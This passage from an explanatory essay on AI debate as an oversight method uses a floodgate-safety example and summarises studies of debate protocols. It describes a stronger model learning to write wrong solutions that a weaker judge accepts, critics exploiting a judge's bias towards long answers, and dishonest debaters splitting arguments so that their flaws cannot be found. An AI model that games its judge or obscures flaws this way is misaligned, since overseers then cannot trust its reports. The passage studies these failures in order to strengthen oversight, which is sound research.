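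A reward for winning doesn't help a rival name a feature it doesn't know about. But the rival could have challenged the arithmetic by pointing out that nothing in the file rules out a single fault that stops both gates. If the teacher then couldn't cite a document, the official would have had a reason to visit the site. Unlike an independent teacher, the rival has an incentive to look for that kind of weakness.

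In most of the AI debates above, both sides were copies of one model, and copies are likely to miss the same things and make the same errors. The official could use a different model as the rival, but it would help more to give the rival access to documents the teacher hasn't seen, or to let it send questions to the engineers.

Even a rival with all the facts may fail to present them. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in the human debates, the debater with the right answer failed to present important evidence when it was needed, despite having the whole story. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters had the same weakness, most often because they chose poor quotations. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer such mistakes, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

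### Decisive omissions and trivial ones

Every simplified explanation leaves out many details, and a rival AI that is rewarded when the official refuses the plan will present whichever omission sounds worst, even if the plan is safe. So the official has to tell a decisive omission from a trivial one, and judges aren't always good at this. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts in the human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

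In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed how a critic can exploit a weak judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions. When the stronger model trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When it also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic's replies kept getting longer until it was winning on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but made complicated flaws harder to explain.

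The official could set a similar limit and require the rival to say how the omission changes the flood risk and where she can check it. The objection about the power supply passes, because the power supply raises the risk from 0.0001 to 0.0051, above her limit of 0.001. Suppose the rival objects instead that the lesson ignores a worn hinge on each gate, which raises each gate's chance of failing from 1% to 1.1%. The chance that both fail becomes 0.011 × 0.011, or about 0.00012, which is below her limit, so she can ignore the hinges. This test won't work when nobody can estimate how much an omission changes the risk.

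A critic that is free to agree with the plan has less reason to exaggerate its faults. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' paper had this freedom, and they mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers rather than by inventing faults. Such a critic might be less helpful to a busy official than it sounds, because missing a fault at a dam is more dangerous than inventing one.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even a correct verdict doesn't determine which true facts the debaters show the judge.

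### Flaws that neither side can find

Some arguments are too long for the judge to read, so Irving and his colleagues proposed that one debater split a claim into smaller ones and the other pick one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to check. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and they found it in early trials with people as well as in theory.

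*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which would take more computing power than anyone has. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right, and lose the debate.

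In their protocol, first published in 2025, Bob gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off it was. If one of ten claims is false and Bob has no idea which, he gives each a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim in the same way, he will be off by about one point in the next round. Alice therefore earns very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

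An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to the smaller claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in those claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. (The 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition.) For example, if the question is what most studies of a drug find, and two-thirds find that it works, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

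Bob can beat even an unstable false argument, so the protocol errs towards refusing good plans rather than approving bad ones. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob may need more computing power than Alice. It also assumes that the person who checks the final claim gets it right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proved a stronger result that holds for each question separately. In this version, Bob can either dispute one of the smaller claims or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to a single error. If Alice relies on 50 supportive papers out of 99, one bad paper would overturn her majority, and Bob can win by pointing this out without finding a bad paper.

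Safety arguments are often this fragile. If the teacher argues that none of 200 pieces of equipment can stop both gates, one exception is enough to flood the town. Under either set of rules, the teacher would struggle to win with that argument even if it were true. The teacher would do better if each gate also had a hand crank that staff could reach in a storm, because the town could then survive a mistake about the power supply.

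Li and colleagues also assume that people can easily tell whether the smaller claims, if true, would settle the question. This assumption fails for the floodgate lesson, which rests on two true claims, one for each gate, that the gate has a 1% chance of failing from its own faults. A rival that could only dispute those claims would lose. The official would first have to insist that the teacher add a third claim, "No single fault can stop both gates". A rival that had never seen the wiring plans could then give that claim a low probability, and the teacher would have to find evidence for it.
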